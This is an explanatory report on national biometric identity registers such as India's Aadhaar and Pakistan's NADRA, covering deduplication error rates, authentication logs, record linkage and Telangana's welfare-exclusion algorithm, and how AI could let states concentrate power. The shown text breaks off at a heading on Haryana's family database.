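# National digital identity systems and the risk of AI-enabled state control

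## What a national identity database is and how it could concentrate power

A national identity database is a state register with one record per resident, which many agencies use to establish who someone is. A record usually links a name, birth date and address to a unique number and, in a growing number of countries, to fingerprints, iris scans or an image of the face. India's system, Aadhaar, covers more than a billion people, and Pakistan's, kept by the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), covers more than 200 million. Such a register gives many poor people their first usable proof of identity. It also gives whoever controls it a list of the whole population and a way to recognise each person on it, and artificial intelligence is making that list easier to search and act on. The worry is that combining the register with AI lets rulers govern with fewer helpers and stay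 in power longer.

### One resident opens a bank account

Indian banks must check the identity of new customers, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"). The Reserve Bank of India's *FAQs on Master Direction on KYC* (2025) list what a person opening a savings account can use as identification: a passport, a driving licence, a voter card, a job card from the rural employment scheme, a letter from the National Population Register, or proof of holding an Aadhaar number. The customer must also provide a tax number or a form in its place. Aadhaar is optional unless the customer wants a state subsidy or benefit for which the law requires it.

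A person's record is added to a national identity database when they enroll. *A Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems* (Dunstone, 2021), a World Bank guide, describes the usual procedure. The applicant shows a birth certificate or similar document, or brings an "introducer" who vouches for them. An operator scans their fingers, eyes or face. Software turns each image into a template, a compact description of its distinguishing features, and compares it with the templates of everyone already on file so that nobody gets two records (deduplication). In India, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the Aadhaar identity system, then issues a permanent 12-digit number.

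She carries the number on a card or in UIDAI's phone app. Because anyone could copy the number, the bank uses the checking service. According to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), a statement to parliament, a bank must first sign up with UIDAI. It then sends her number along with a one-time code from her phone, a fingerprint, an iris or face scan, or her personal details. UIDAI compares these with her record and tells the bank whether they match.

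UIDAI's answer to an identity check can include much more than yes or no. Under an early circular from the Reserve Bank of India, UIDAI sent the bank the customer's name, age, gender and photograph after the customer consented. The consent form at HDFC Bank, a large private bank, also covers the customer's registered mobile number. The check also leaves an entry in an authentication log.

Her tax number links the bank account to the tax department. A central KYC registry gives her another identifier, which her next bank can use, if she agrees, to download her papers instead of asking for them again. If she draws benefits, there are more links. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) reports over 3,100 benefit schemes in the Aadhaar system, along with more than 360 public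 services. A neighbour with none of the listed documents can still open a "small account" by providing a photograph and signing or giving a thumbprint in front of a bank officer. This account has restrictions and initially lasts twelve months.

### Verification and identification

The check at the bank was a verification, or one-to-one (1:1) comparison, in which the software compared the customer only with the record she claimed as hers. The search for duplicates when she enrolled was an identification, or one-to-many (1:N) search, which compares a sample from an unknown person with the whole database. The US standards institute NIST gives the passport gate as an example of verification, and the search for a criminal suspect or a driver with two licences as examples of identification.

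Both yield a similarity score, and somebody has to set the threshold for a match. But searching the whole register produces far more false matches than checking one record. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. An impostor who claims the Chennai customer's record then succeeds one time in a million. At the same error rate, comparing a stranger's fingerprint with 1.34 billion records would produce 1,340 false matches on average. A register of that size therefore needs biometrics from several body parts per person. *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) reports that Aadhaar has historically required all ten fingerprints and iris scans.

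The political difference between verification and identification matters more than the mathematical one. Verification requires a person to be present and claim an identity, while identification requires only a sample, which can be a photograph of someone who doesn't know a search is under way. Any state that checks its whole population for duplicate enrolments already has a one-to-many search system covering everyone. Blurred street camera images are harder to match than careful enrolment scans, but the main barrier to police searches is a rule about who may use the system.

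### Centralised, federated and user-held designs

In a centralised design, one state body holds the register and responds to identity checks, as UIDAI does. The World Bank's *Federated Ecosystems for Digital ID* (2022) notes that people also use "centralized" for systems in which every agency issues its own separate ID, which is nearly the opposite.

In a federated design, several identity providers, public or private, issue credentials under shared rules, and a hub passes their confirmations of a person's identity to the office that requested them. Norwegians can choose among six electronic IDs to access over 1,000 public services. In a user-held design, the issuer gives the resident a digitally signed credential, which she stores in a wallet on her phone. A bank can check the credential against a registry of trusted issuers without contacting the issuer, so the issuer need not learn that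 she went to the bank. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the wallet takes the role of identity provider.

Real systems do not fit neatly into these categories. Four of the six Norwegian IDs listed by the World Bank use the same national identity number at login, so letting people choose a provider does not remove the common number. The World Bank classes Singapore as a single-provider system, while Larkin and DiResta quote the Singaporean official in charge calling it a "federated ecosystem of somewhat centralized sources". India has added a user-held element to a centralised system. Bilkul Online's *UIDAI onboards 300 OVSEs strengthening Aadhaar offline verification* (2026) reports that UIDAI has signed up 300 organisations for offline verification, in which the holder presents signed Aadhaar data without a live query to the register. Larkin and DiResta compared seven countries and concluded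 that most still rely on central issuers and state-controlled storage, so the centralised case is the first concern.

### Aadhaar and NADRA

The Indian government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) on 28 January 2009 as an office attached to the Planning Commission. UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar number on 29 September 2010, to a resident of Nandurbar in Maharashtra, but became a statutory authority under the Ministry of Electronics and IT only on 12 July 2016. It had generated about 1.43 billion numbers by September 2025, and about 1.34 billion people held a live one by March 2026. Most of the difference is presumably people who have died. Aadhaar has been used for more than 170 billion identity checks. There are now around 100 million a day, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026), and UIDAI is preparing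 for 250 to 300 million.

The Government of Pakistan's *The National Database and Registration Authority Ordinance, 2000* (2000), which established NADRA, dates from 10 March 2000, when both houses of parliament were suspended under the emergency declared the previous October. The government appoints NADRA's chairman and members. UNDP's *From Registration to Trust* (2026), a favourable account of the agency, mentions in passing that the present chairman is a lieutenant general.

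Pakistan's NADRA has registered 227 million people, nearly 97% of the population, according to the summary of its latest annual report to the interior ministry in Dawn's *Over 31m births registered with UCs yet to be added* (2026). However, 31.9 million births registered with local councils had not yet been added. NADRA holds face images of 170 million people, iris scans of 7 million, and 1.68 billion fingerprints (Radio Pakistan's *227m citizens registered with NADRA, coverage reaches to 97%* (2026) gives 1.64 billion). It carried out 445 million biometric checks in 2025. India's Aadhaar carries out that many checks in five days, although its count also includes checks made with one-time codes.

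India and Pakistan both started their identity systems without an ordinary act of parliament. India ran its system under an executive notification for nearly six years after issuing the first number, and Pakistan's president issued the founding law for its system while no legislature was sitting. In both countries, any democratic debate about the system's limits came after it was set up.

### Why governments build them

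The stated reasons for building national identity databases are mostly good. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from just over a billion in 2017. Over half of them are children whose births nobody registered. About 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, which they need for phone calls and mobile money. When India's identity authority, UIDAI, started work, a third of the country's people had no birth certificate.

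Preventing welfare fraud is the second motive, and for Aadhaar it was close to the original one. The project grew out of a 2006 plan to number families below the poverty line, and UIDAI's brief was to create an identity "robust enough to eliminate duplicate and fake identities". Duplicate records let a person draw the same ration twice, and fake ones let someone collect rations for years in the name of a person who doesn't exist.

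Digital ID can also save money and time. UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, told a fintech conference in September 2026 that Aadhaar had allowed trust "to be established at a distance and at a very low cost". Slides from the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, include a projection that Ethiopia could nearly halve the time that banking, telecom and notary transactions take by integrating its Fayda ID into them. UNDP gives the example of a family hit by a flood, which could prove its identity, household and eligibility once instead of to each department in turn, as it must now.

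Some governments intended their identity systems for more than welfare and convenience from the start. In December 2006, India set up a group of ministers to combine its new identity number with the National Population Register, which falls under citizenship law. Larkin and DiResta quote the purposes of Nigeria's system as "law enforcement, intelligence, social and economic development".

### Five steps from a register to control

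The concern about power is that a state can find a person, link that person's records, judge the person from them, and then act on that judgement, all with few staff.

A national identity database can be used to find one person among millions, by number or by face, and to join records held by separate offices, which is easy when they all store the same number. Delhi's government is setting up a Unified Citizen Data Platform, and Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026) reports that checks on it using Aadhaar, India's national ID, will be voluntary, with other documents accepted. In Pakistan, Dawn reported, President Arif Alvi issued an ordinance in 2021 requiring other bodies to hand their data immediately to NADRA, the national registration authority.

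Judging people is already routine in banking. Indian banks sort every customer into a risk category based on identity, social and financial status, location and type of transaction. The Reserve Bank's rules do not require them to tell customers their category or the reasons for it. A state could use much the same procedure to judge people's loyalty, though it would need different data and rules.

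A state with an identity register can act against someone by blocking or cancelling their identity card, without arresting them or visiting their house. In the NADRA ordinance, the Government of Pakistan made identity cards necessary for certain purposes and allowed officials to cancel, impound or confiscate them. The High Court of Sindh said that blocking a person's card on mere suspicion, without a hearing, amounts to "depriving him nearly from all the necessities".

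Police forces did all four of these things with paper and informers long before computers. The fifth step is new, and AI matters most there because most of the labour used to go into reading files, comparing faces and scoring people. Rules can require people to keep doing some of this work. Indian banks, for instance, must have an authorised official review any decision by software to reject a customer's KYC application.

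A country can build an identity register without taking the further steps that lead to state control. Estonia makes its ID card compulsory, and 99% of residents have a digital ID, yet Estonians can look up who has opened their data, when, and for what purpose. A register alone is far from enough for control, but it makes those further steps easier for a government that wants to take them.

### Why the number of helpers matters

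In a state that keeps its records on paper, a ruler who wants to cut off several thousand opponents needs clerks to search the files in every office, informants to supply addresses, bank managers to freeze accounts and police to go to people's homes. He has to pay all of them, so he has to choose his targets. Any of them can stall, lose the file, warn the target or talk to a newspaper. Because the ruler can't do without them as a group, he also has to keep them reasonably content, which rules out some policies, such as those that would harm their own families and home towns. Even slow or self-interested officials limit him in these ways, so the limits don't depend on officials being brave.

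Officials' discretion was never a dependable limit on state power. Many officials have carried out terrible orders, and a clerk who can use his discretion to shield a neighbour can also use it to demand a bribe. Pakistan's ordinance lists "minimizing scope for corruption" among its aims, and a database serves that aim by taking decisions away from clerks. Unfortunately, honest clerks also lose the discretion they could have used to protect people.

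Rulers with such a database still need people to staff registration centres, run the servers and make the arrests. NADRA had 938 centres open at the end of 2025. But a clerk at a registration counter has no say in what headquarters later does with the record. The people whose refusal would make a difference become fewer and more senior. This is the plausible core of the concern, but it does not yet establish that rulers with such systems stay in power longer.

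Those are two separate claims, so this report uses a separate term for each. Power concentration is a shift that lets fewer people control a state with less need for others' cooperation. Entrenchment is a fall in the chance that anyone can remove those in power, by election or otherwise. A president who governs through a handful of aides and a database, then loses an election and leaves office, has concentrated power without entrenching himself. A mass party that rewrites the electoral law in its own favour entrenches itself, but it has not concentrated power if it still depends on thousands of local bosses.

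Almost every identity system has safeguards on paper, so "a check that held" here means a design, law or ruling that still limited officials after someone in power tried to get past it. A safeguard that nobody has tried to break is not evidence either way. Delhi's promise to keep Aadhaar voluntary on its new platform, which dates from November 2026, is still untested.

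## Enrolment, compulsory use and the record of every check

### Enrolling in Aadhaar

People enrol in Aadhaar at a counter that an outside agency usually runs for UIDAI. CAG's *Report No. 24 of 2021* (2021), an audit of UIDAI by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, counted 436 such agencies in March 2021. The operator types in the applicant's name, date of birth, gender and address, and any phone number and email address the applicant offers. The applicant also declares that she has lived in India for at least 182 days of the past twelve months. The auditors found that UIDAI asked for no document as proof of this.

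The operator then takes the applicant's biometrics. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a paper by six UIDAI staff and two academics, describes the routine. The applicant presses the four fingers of each hand and both thumbs onto a scanner. A near-infrared camera photographs both irises, and an ordinary camera photographs her face. If the scans fail a quality check four times, the operator can complete the enrolment anyway, because the law entitles every resident to a number, including labourers with worn fingertips and people with missing fingers.

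The software encrypts the file and sends it to UIDAI's central database. UIDAI first compares the typed details with existing records, which catches people who simply applied twice. Other programs grade the images and look for fakes, such as silicone fingers, printed irises, or a photograph with the eyes cut out and real eyes behind it. Some people trying to enrol twice present their toes instead of their fingers. A toe print matches nothing on file, so a search for duplicates would miss it and the person would receive a second number.

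To search for duplicates, the new system that Koner and colleagues describe represents each person as a list of 3,456 numbers and scores how close the applicant's list is to everyone else's. UIDAI has so far relied on three commercial matching systems. If one flags a duplicate, another checks the result, and a person reviews the case before UIDAI rejects anyone. An applicant who passes these checks gets a random 12-digit number by post.

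UIDAI enrols children under five without a biometric search. It takes a photograph, links the child's number to a parent's, and collects fingerprints and iris scans at five and again at fifteen. It had issued about 115 million numbers this way by March 2019. CAG objected that nobody had shown these numbers to be unique, and UIDAI replied that few duplicates had turned up.

### The arithmetic of false matches

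The 1,340 false matches in the earlier example are the number of people enrolled multiplied by the false-match rate per comparison. Even at a rate of one in a billion, checking an honest applicant against 1.4 billion records would produce 1.4 false matches on average, and about three in four such applicants would have at least one.

Fingerprints alone struggle to meet a false match rate of one in a billion. When Koner and colleagues set their software to that rate using all ten fingers, it recognised 96.25% of genuine matches. Nearly 4% of people trying to enrol twice would have gone undetected, and reviewers would still have had more false alarms to check than there were applicants.

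Checking a different part of the body as well reduces false matches because a stranger then has to resemble the applicant in two unrelated ways. If one stranger in a million matched on fingers and one in a million on irises, and the two were independent, only one in a trillion would match on both. The expected number of false matches in a register of 1.4 billion would fall to 0.0014. Adding more fingers or a second eye helps less than multiplying the rates would imply, because manual work that wears down one finger usually wears down the rest, and cataracts tend to affect both eyes.

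The gain is still very large. Koner and colleagues searched 20 million Aadhaar records, with the software set to raise a false alarm for one honest applicant in a thousand. These are the shares of real duplicates that it missed:

| Biometrics used | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|
| One iris | 85.5% |
| Face | 63.6% |
| One finger | 60.3% |
| Face and both irises | 13.7% |
| Ten fingers | 1.3% |
| Ten fingers and face | 0.51% |
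| Ten fingers and both irises | 0.14% |

With all three together the software missed less than 0.1%.

UIDAI's second reason for scanning irises was to include people whose fingerprints are hard to read. In an answer to parliament, the Ministry of Planning quoted the committee that advised UIDAI in December 2009. The committee acknowledged that nobody had ever carried out deduplication on this scale, and that the best result until then was 99% accuracy with good fingerprints and at most fifty million records. In field trials the next year, operators captured irises even from many blind people. UIDAI photographed faces from the start but left them out of the search for duplicates for some years because face recognition in 2009 was too poor to help.

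### How accurate is the register?

UIDAI (2012) published error rates after testing the system on 84 million enrolments. The system missed 0.035% of the duplicates submitted to it and could not use the biometrics of 0.14% of people. The full report, UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, adds that the system wrongly matched 0.057% of honest applicants to someone else. At a million enrolments a day, reviewers would have to resolve about 570 such cases daily. UIDAI expected only a few thousand duplicate numbers once it had enrolled all 1.2 billion residents.

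Hans Verghese Mathews, a mathematical modeller at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru, applied the result of the same test to the whole country in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (2016). UIDAI had compared four million stored records with the rest of the 84 million and found 2,309 matches, which puts the chance that two strangers match, r, at roughly one in 145 billion. If N people are enrolled, the chance that a newcomer matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which is very nearly N × r when r is tiny. At 1.2 billion people, that is about 0.008, so one person in 121, or nearly ten million people, would match somebody else. At 1.4 billion, it would be one in 104.

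In *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), UIDAI replied that Mathews had made "serious mathematical errors". It later argued that nobody can extrapolate from a single data point, least of all for a system that combines several biometrics. It also said that its reviewers resolve false matches, so no one loses an Aadhaar number because of them. In *A request for specifics* (2016), Mathews asked UIDAI to identify the faulty step. He wrote that he had derived the growth from the standard assumption that comparisons are independent, not by fitting a curve to the data. His colleague Prakash (2016) noted that UIDAI had written in its own report that the false-match rate "grows linearly with the database size".

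Mathews has the stronger case on the mathematics, but his conclusion that Aadhaar would "badly fail to uniquely identify individuals" goes too far. Reviewers check false matches, so two people whom the software confuses can still end up with separate, correct records. His formula does predict the reviewers' workload. He calculated that by the time 1.1 billion people had enrolled, about 4.2 million of them would have matched someone already on file. CAG reports that by March 2019 UIDAI's automatic systems had cleared 1.11 billion numbers and UIDAI had issued 8.9 million after manual deduplication. The 8.9 million isn't directly comparable with Mathews's figure, because reviewers also handled applicants whose poor scans the vendors had rejected, but the actual workload was no lighter than he predicted.

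Far more duplicates slipped through than UIDAI had forecast. CAG found that UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, while UIDAI's 2012 assumptions imply about 2,100 for the whole country. Either far more people tried to enrol twice than UIDAI expected, or the system missed more of them, or many duplicates were enrolled by routes without a biometric search, such as the one for small children. UIDAI told the auditors that deduplication was 99.9% accurate and somewhat worse for people with poor biometrics. It also said that an automatic process cleans up duplicates, but did not say how often it runs or what it finds. Residents in the Bengaluru region had reported 5,388 duplicates themselves over five years.

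In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* (2026), Subhashis Banerjee, a computer scientist at Ashoka University, points out that the 99.9% figure is UIDAI's own and that no outside body has had access to the live database to test it. He also argues that the task is close to unmanageable, since comparing everyone with everyone takes about 10^18 comparisons over the life of the programme.

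The paper by Koner and colleagues weakens the second criticism. One of their servers, with eight Nvidia H100 chips, compares a hundred applicants a second with every one of 40 million records. At that capacity, about forty servers could hold the entire register. Accuracy is the harder problem. When false alarms were limited to one applicant in a thousand, the system missed 0.15% of duplicates among a million records and 4% among 220 million. Allowing five false alarms in a thousand cut the second figure to 0.3%. The researchers write that extending the system to all 1.55 billion records, which include the dead, "will require significant innovations". Most of the researchers work for UIDAI, so Banerjee's complaint about the lack of an outside audit still stands.

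These errors matter a great deal to someone wrongly flagged as a cheat, but they offer little protection against state misuse of the register. Even if one number in a thousand were a duplicate, officials could still find almost anyone.

### Family ties and children's irises in Pakistan

NADRA's register in Pakistan also records family ties. An official can therefore use one person's record to find their relatives, whether to settle an inheritance or to put pressure on an exile. Aadhaar holds much less family information. It stores a relative's number when a parent enrols a child or when someone enrols through the head of the family, but most adults can enrol with their own documents.

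Pakistan is now collecting more biometrics from children. *NADRA expands iris scan facility* (Khan, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 counters can scan the irises of people under 18, who make up around 46% of the population. NADRA's spokesman, Shabahat Ali, said that if a child's record has no photograph, another parent could use that identity for their own child. Iris scans also give elderly people and manual workers an alternative to fingerprints, and NADRA has told banks that they can verify such customers by face. NADRA held iris scans of only 7 million people at its last count, so the expansion could change the register considerably. Combined with the family records, the scans would give the state a biometric record of many Pakistanis from childhood, linked to their parents.

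### How a voluntary number became hard to refuse

UIDAI offered Aadhaar as a right, but after the launch in September 2010 the government made the number a condition of one welfare scheme after another, including subsidised food and wages from the rural employment programme. By the end of March 2016 UIDAI had issued 999 million numbers. The Aadhaar Act, notified on 26 March that year, let the government require the number for centrally funded subsidies and benefits, but most of the people it could affect had already enrolled.

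Requirements outside welfare followed quickly. On 23 March 2017 the telecoms department told phone companies to link every mobile number to an Aadhaar number. Amended money-laundering rules that year required the link for bank accounts, and section 139AA of the Income Tax Act required it for tax numbers. A regulation of 7 July 2017 required any government agency that demanded Aadhaar for a benefit to ensure that people without a number could enrol, if necessary by opening an enrolment centre on its premises.

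The Supreme Court struck down the Aadhaar requirements for bank accounts and phones on 26 September 2018 but upheld those for tax and welfare. An ordinance of 2 March 2019, which became an act that July, restored Aadhaar as a voluntary option for SIM cards and bank accounts.

No single rule in this sequence made Aadhaar compulsory for everyone, since a well-off person could give up subsidised cooking gas and a poor person might never file a tax return. But few people need neither welfare nor a tax number, and the requirements also apply indirectly. A bank may not insist on Aadhaar for an ordinary account, but it asks for a tax number, which has to be linked to Aadhaar. A customer who declines to give the bank an Aadhaar number has usually already given it to the tax authorities.

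Businesses also adopt the number because it is convenient. Once nearly everyone has it, a shop or a bank saves money by building its procedures around it, and people with other papers become awkward cases. *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, as saying in September 2026 that once the Aadhaar app reached 50 or 60 million downloads, businesses "automatically start" wanting to embed Aadhaar in their workflows. More than 600 organisations now use it, according to IANS. CAG counted 164 active "authentication user agencies" in March 2021, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of body.

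### One check, from the counter to the register and back

When a woman collects her rice at a ration shop that uses Aadhaar checks, the shop's device scans her finger and encrypts the scan. The state food department, as the "requesting entity", sends the scan and her Aadhaar number to a go-between that has a secure leased line to UIDAI. There were 22 such go-betweens in March 2021. The central database looks up the one record with that number, compares the fingerprints and returns a yes or a no by the same route, which reaches the shopkeeper moments later.

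Banks can get a customer's details, as well as confirmation of identity, through a service called e-KYC. Under its 2019 price list, UIDAI charged private companies 20 rupees for e-KYC and half a rupee for a yes-or-no identity check, and exempted government bodies. Most checks use one fingerprint or a face. In tests by Koner and colleagues, their single-finger software failed to recognise the right person about 3% of the time.

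An Aadhaar check confirms a person's identity but does not limit what the organisation requesting it does next. Banerjee recalls that retail agents for Airtel, a phone company, checked customers' fingerprints for SIM cards and used the same checks to open accounts for them at Airtel's payments bank without telling them. India pays subsidies into whichever account a person last linked to Aadhaar, so about 1.9 billion rupees in cooking-gas subsidies went into more than three million accounts that customers had not asked for. UIDAI suspended Airtel's access in December 2017, after the subsidies had been paid.

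### What the authentication log holds

To be useful, an entry in UIDAI's authentication log must identify the Aadhaar number, the organisation that requested the check, the time and the result. UIDAI could hardly bill companies per check without knowing which company had requested it. The 2016 regulations also require the organisations and the intermediaries to keep their own logs. UIDAI could originally archive its entries for five years, but since the 2018 judgment the limit has been six months.

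The system now handles about 100 million checks a day, up from 70 million when Mishra first wrote UIDAI's annual report. At the current rate, a six-month log would hold about 18 billion entries at any moment. If daily checks rise to as many as 300 million, as planned, it would hold around 50 billion. Mishra has also released a software kit that lets other companies build Aadhaar face checks into their apps, and he expects people to let AI agents handle some of their checks within three years.

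A made-up example gives an idea of what an official could learn from the log. Sunita is a building worker, and these are her entries for one week:

| Time | Who asked | Answer | What an official could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 07:40 | State food department | No, no, yes | She is poor enough for rations, and her fingerprints are worn |
| Tuesday, 09:15 | Public health insurance scheme | Yes | She is having hospital treatment |
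| Wednesday, 18:05 | Phone company | Yes, with details | She has a new SIM card |
| Thursday, 11:30 | Private bank | Yes, with details | She is opening an account |
| Saturday, 08:50 | Food department of another state | Yes | She has left home |

None of the entries contains a diagnosis, a bank balance or a phone call, but six months of them would reveal a good deal. Treatment every second Tuesday suggests a chronic illness. If the health scheme checks the same man within three minutes of Sunita each time, he probably travels with her. Few people have as many checks in a week as she does in this one. For 1.34 billion people, 100 million checks a day is an average of one per person every thirteen days, and 300 million would be one every four or five. People who live on benefits presumably leave many more entries than people who don't.

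UIDAI argues that its log cannot be used for profiling because each check involves so little information. The organisation requesting a check sends a number and something to compare with the record, and keeps details such as a patient's diagnosis or a customer's bank balance to itself. Koner and colleagues stress that biometric data never leaves the central database and that the matching system returns only a yes or a no. The log entry should be deleted after six months.

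This is a fair answer to the fear that UIDAI stores everyone's medical and financial history. It is a much weaker answer to the fear that someone could infer such details from the pattern of checks, because the name of the organisation, such as a cancer hospital, often reveals the purpose. An official who has read the log also knows which organisations to ask for the rest, and they all have Sunita on file under the same number. Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*, add that whoever operates a central identity database can always observe, alter or refuse its use, whatever the user wants. They are promoting a rival design, but their point follows from the data being held centrally. Gaire, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsensing and privacy in smart city applications*, recommend that neither the business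 nor the identity service should store any information about a person's authentication. People could then no longer check their own history for uses they didn't authorise, which the Aadhaar regulations now let them do.

The holder and UIDAI can see the log, and each organisation can see its own part of it. The Aadhaar Act also permits disclosure in the interest of national security. With a central log, security officials need the cooperation of one agency instead of every office that Sunita visited. Outside scrutiny of UIDAI has been limited. When CAG's auditors examined it, they could not get some records, including the details of authentications.

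## Joining government records into one file per person

The ration office, the health scheme and the bank each keep their own file on Sunita, the imaginary building worker. If every office has stored the same number for her, a program can join the files by looking up that number in each one. If the offices use different numbers, or none, a program can compare names, birth dates and addresses and estimate how likely two entries are to describe the same person. Both methods are forms of record linkage. A system that does this for a whole population and lets officials search the result is a citizen-data platform.

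### Matching on a shared number

Joining two files on a shared number takes very little skill. A program finds each number from one list in the other and puts the two entries on one line. An ordinary laptop can do this for millions of people, and can add more files just as easily if they use the same number. In India, governments therefore ask departments to add Aadhaar numbers, the national ID numbers, to their existing lists, which officials call "seeding". The US government now lets officials search SAVE, its database for checking immigration status, by Social Security number.

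Matching records by ID number fails when a clerk has attached the number to the wrong person. People's Archive of Rural India, a journalism site, reported that Pathan Mahammad Ali Khan, a vegetable seller in Andhra Pradesh, linked his Aadhaar number to his ration card after the state made this mandatory. His name disappeared from the card in his village, his photograph appeared on a card in a city more than 250 kilometres away, and he stopped getting rations. An official told him that some names were turning up even farther away. The software checks only whether the numbers match, so it could not mark this match as doubtful.

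### Matching on names, dates and addresses

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, set out a general method for joining files that share no ID number. For each field, m is the chance that the field agrees when two entries belong to the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. If the field agrees, the method adds a weight of log2(m/u) to the pair's score. If it disagrees, the method adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The score is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that both entries describe one person.

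Agreement on sex is worth only one bit, because half of all strangers would agree too. Agreement on a full birth date is worth far more. These values are invented but plausible for India:

| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.98 | 1 in 25,000 | +14.6 | −5.6 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
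| Postal code | 0.90 | 1 in 10,000 | +13.1 | −3.3 |

If all four fields agree and are independent of one another, the score is about 39 bits. Before any comparison, the odds that a random entry in a register of 1.4 billion people is Sunita's are one in 1.4 billion. Raising those odds to even takes log2(1.4 billion), or about 30 bits, and the remaining eight or so bits raise them to about 300 to one in favor of a match.

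Four facts that appear on most official forms can therefore be used instead of a national number to join files. Some countries give each person a different number in each area of government (a sector-specific identifier) so that nobody can join the files by number. This makes joining files harder but doesn't prevent it if every file also contains a name, a birth date and an address.

Real files are messier than the table. Suppose Sunita has moved, and only one of the two offices has her new address. The postal code then subtracts three bits instead of adding thirteen, and the odds swing from 300 to one in favour of a match to 300 to one against. If instead her surname is one that one person in twenty shares, agreement on it adds about four bits rather than ten. The odds fall to six to one, so about one such match in seven would be wrong. Clerks often enter 1 January for people who don't know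 their birthday, and agreement on that date is little more evidence than agreement on the year. The fields aren't independent either. In a village where half the families have the same surname, matching the surname adds almost no evidence once the postal code has matched.

Comparing more fields can supply some of the missing information needed to tell people apart. A phone number helps a lot, though families share phones. Searching a smaller population also helps, since identifying one resident of a state of 30 million takes only about 25 bits of information.

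Offices may also spell the same person's name differently. Amnesty International (2024) gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna", which another office might enter as "N Radha Muralee Krishna". A program that matches only identical text would treat these as two people, so the software has to score how similar the names are. Machine learning can set those scores from examples.

Comparing every record with every other would also take too long, because a collection of 380 million records contains about 7 × 10^16 pairs. Programs first sort the records into blocks, for example by district, and compare only within each block. With 10,000 blocks of equal size, the work would fall ten-thousandfold, but the program would miss matches between records in different blocks. After scoring the pairs, the software groups the records that seem to belong to one person. One wrong link at that stage can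 add everything a stranger owns to that person's file.

Somebody must then decide what score counts as a match. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The program accepts pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves the rest to a clerk. A government can save on clerks by using a single cut-off, but then nobody reviews the doubtful cases. In a welfare system, a low cut-off catches more people who are hiding a car, but it also assigns cars to more people who have never owned one. Amnesty International argues that a state which has paid for such software needs to show savings, and so has a reason to tolerate these false matches. Amnesty could not test this argument because it had no access to the settings of any real system.

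### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

The southern Indian state of Telangana built its platform, Samagra Vedika, without relying on Aadhaar. It began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, the state tried it on food subsidies in 2016 and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. It draws on up to 30 databases, including pensions, land, vehicles, and electricity and water connections. India's finance ministry praised it in 2019 for giving a "360-Degree view" of people, including their families and any criminal history.

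Not every department or official can use the platform, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. Welfare officials must check the platform's findings about an applicant before they decide, and can overrule them if they give reasons and evidence.

Amnesty International inferred from slides Telangana had shown the World Bank that the software compares names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names. Only the name and address appear in every database, so some comparisons may have used little else, giving them far fewer than the 39 bits in the example.

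Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her subsidised rice through such a match. The software mistook her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, for Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and families with a car don't qualify. With a charity's help, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then turned her down because of her income, which the reporters found was below the limit.

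Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. According to a petition described in The Caravan, nobody told the families, who found out when the ration shop refused them. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field, and the judges said the state should have been more cautious, The News Minute reported. About 492,000 families applied. By July the state had decided 205,734 cases and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%.

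The figures cover only families who asked for a check, so they can't support the reporters' conclusion that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong. Families who felt wronged were presumably more likely to ask, though some of the poorest may never have heard that they could. Some of the cancellations also predate Samagra Vedika, and a family can lose a card for reasons unrelated to matching. But the restoration of 15,471 cards is hard to reconcile with an official's remark to South First, a regional news site, that Al Jazeera had highlighted "a single case" of a genuine applicant excluded. The state has said it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases and has corrected most of those errors. It has since used the same software to vet applications for new cards.

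Jayesh Ranjan, the state's top IT official, defended the platform by saying that the in-person checks it replaced were "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". SQ Masood, the campaigner who took the state to court, said that people used to be able to get an answer from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know". These accounts can both be true, because officials who can't explain a decision would find it hard to take a bribe for it or to correct it.

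Outsiders cannot determine how accurate the matching is. Telangana refused to release the source code because the supplier, Posidex, had rights over it. Amnesty International spent most of 2023 trying to test EntityMatch, the general product that Posidex had based the platform on, with data on made-up people. It gave up because the software cost too much.

### Haryana's family database

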